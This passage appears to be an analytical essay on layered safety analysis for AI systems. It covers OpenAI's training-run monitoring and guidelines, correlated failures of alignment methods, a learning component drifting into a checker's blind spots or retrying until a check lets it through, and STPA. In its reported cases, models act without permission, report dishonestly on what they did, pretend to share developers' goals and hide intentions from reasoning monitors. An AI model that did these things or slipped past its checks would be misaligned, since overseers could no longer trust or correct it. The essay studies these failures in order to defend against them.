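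Monitoring counts as a layer only if it is fast enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour is fast enough to stop an agent that is slowly probing a network, but too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

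The three parts can still fail together. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so a model that learns to leave its intentions out of that reasoning becomes both harder to monitor and more dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines address this by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training does not teach the model to make its reasoning look better. Two problems appeared together in GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned OpenAI model. In tests, it went ahead without asking permission more than its predecessor had, and it was less honest about what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the release. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so the defending models would be similar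 to the ones they defend against.

OpenAI's guidelines also require a colleague to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and they let each senior reviewer veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that this would be enough but thought that doing it in full would be a large advance on current practice. The dissenter and the reviewers would all still work for the company that wants to finish the training.

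The September guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described four layers that also apply after release. It said the company relies more on containment during training and more on alignment once people use the model, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown why nobody should rely on containment alone.

### Training methods with the same weaknesses

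Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether combining alignment training methods produces real layers of protection. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. To see which case is closer to the truth, they compare seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them.

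Three of the methods are the easiest to add to the way developers build models now. Developers can reward a model according to people's ratings of its answers, according to ratings by another AI that applies written rules, or according to the judgements of a weaker supervisor that the model is meant to outgrow. Dung and Mai find that five of the seven conditions threaten all three methods:

- The model's abilities improve very quickly or jump far ahead of those of its supervisor.
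- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Further training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

If half of each method's failures came from a condition that makes all three fail, the three together would still fail about half as often as one method alone. Relief valves that share a cause of failure have a similar problem.

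Some pairs of techniques, such as debate and representation engineering, overlap much less. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that go with a trait such as honesty. Of the seven conditions, only the last one listed above clearly threatens both techniques. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though they know of no leading general-purpose model trained by debate.

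They call their analysis exploratory. It records whether a condition threatens a method, but not how likely the condition is or how often the method would then fail. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table marks representation engineering as vulnerable to wrong lessons from training, but a later passage lists pretended alignment as the method's only weakness.

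The objection also applies to only part of OpenAI's position. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, testing and governance, which they describe as promising additions because these measures work so differently. Their argument is strongest against a developer that counts several training methods as separate layers. An analyst would avoid the problem by counting all the training once, as a reason to expect a lower error rate, much as a shift of operators counts as one layer however many alarms it has.

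### Errors that collect where the checker is weak

The layer formula works for the distillation column because the cooling does not fail more often when the relief valve is stuck. A component that learns can break this assumption.

Suppose the program makes ten errors a year, nine of a kind that the second model always catches and one of a kind that it always misses. The second model's miss rate is 10%. Every few months, the company retrains the program on its own record and treats each payment that went through as a good example. The program stops making the first kind of error, because the second model blocked those payments. It learns the second kind from payments that went through, and now makes three of those errors a year. The second model's miss rate has risen from 10% to 100% without any hostility from the program, and three times as many bad payments reach the employee. The log looks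 better, because the second model no longer blocks anything.

A component can also find a gap without retraining, by trying again. Suppose the second model has a 10% chance of missing a bad payment on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Three tries would get the payment through about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI makes a related point that the persistence of models built for long tasks gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

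The company can reduce some of this risk by not training the program on the checker's decisions and by limiting the number of attempts. Anthropic's agent, for example, stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. A program that stays unchanged between audits cannot drift through training, though dishonest suppliers can still learn which invoices get through. The company could also plant many kinds of errors to see whether the checker has a blind spot before the program's errors collect there.

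These measures help, but the remaining risk is hard to quantify. The cautious choice is to assume that any safeguard the component has had a chance to learn about will catch nothing, and to see what protection is left. In the invoice example, that is the £50,000 account, which doesn't depend on errors being random. The chemical industry takes a similar approach to intruders, who also choose when to act, by asking for at least one safeguard that no computer can disable.

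### Accidents in which every part works

The last objection comes from Leveson's system safety approach, which holds that harm often comes from the way parts interact and that an analysis of separate failures will miss it. Dobbe's example is a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla when a truck crossed its path while the car was steering itself. American investigators found that the system had not been designed to recognize a crossing truck. The car's design also let drivers take their attention off the road for long periods. The software worked as designed, and a layer analysis might still have counted an attentive driver as a safeguard.

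The invoice program could cause harm in the same way. Suppose staff set the account balance each Monday to whatever the program paid out the week before, to stop money from piling up. The bills usually come to £45,000 a week, but in one holiday week they are only £20,000, so the next Monday staff set the balance to £20,000. The program pays £20,000 of that week's bills and holds the rest, so the following Monday the balance is £20,000 again. Under this rule, it can never rise. After ten weeks the company owes its suppliers £250,000, and some of them stop delivering. Every payment is correct and the spending cap holds, so neither the second model nor the employee has an error to catch.

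*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the steps of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding such cases. The analyst lists the losses that matter to the people involved and draws who controls what, and what information comes back to them. For each control action, the analyst asks whether giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could cause harm. Finally, the analyst works out how each harmful case could happen. For the invoice account, the analyst would reach "staff put in too little while bills are waiting" and then notice that nobody shows the staff the figure for bills on hold. Adding it to the Monday report would prevent the accident.

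Rismani and colleagues tried the method on a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin dosing system and image generators that artists use. They found that its main steps apply to AI but need adapting where a model is opaque, acts on its own or produces complex output. The three case studies show that analysts can use the method on AI, but not that the systems then cause less harm. The method also takes time. For the insulin system, one researcher met monthly with the developers for eight months.

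A defender of layer analysis can reply that its originators expected a team to find the hazards by other means first, and then to calculate only a small share of the cases. For the invoice program, STPA could find the hazards, and layer analysis could then handle the cases with a clear cause and a clear loss. STPA does not produce a frequency, so a company can't use it to decide whether payments of £50,000 need one checker or two.

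The reply is weaker where the safeguards change how people behave. The employee may check payments less closely because a second model has already approved them, and the company may give the program a larger account because it has had no losses. At Buncefield, an unreliable gauge and an unreliable switch each made the site depend more on the other. A layer analysis holds the employee's 10% fixed when the company adds the second model, so it would miss a change in the employee's checking unless somebody measured it again afterwards.
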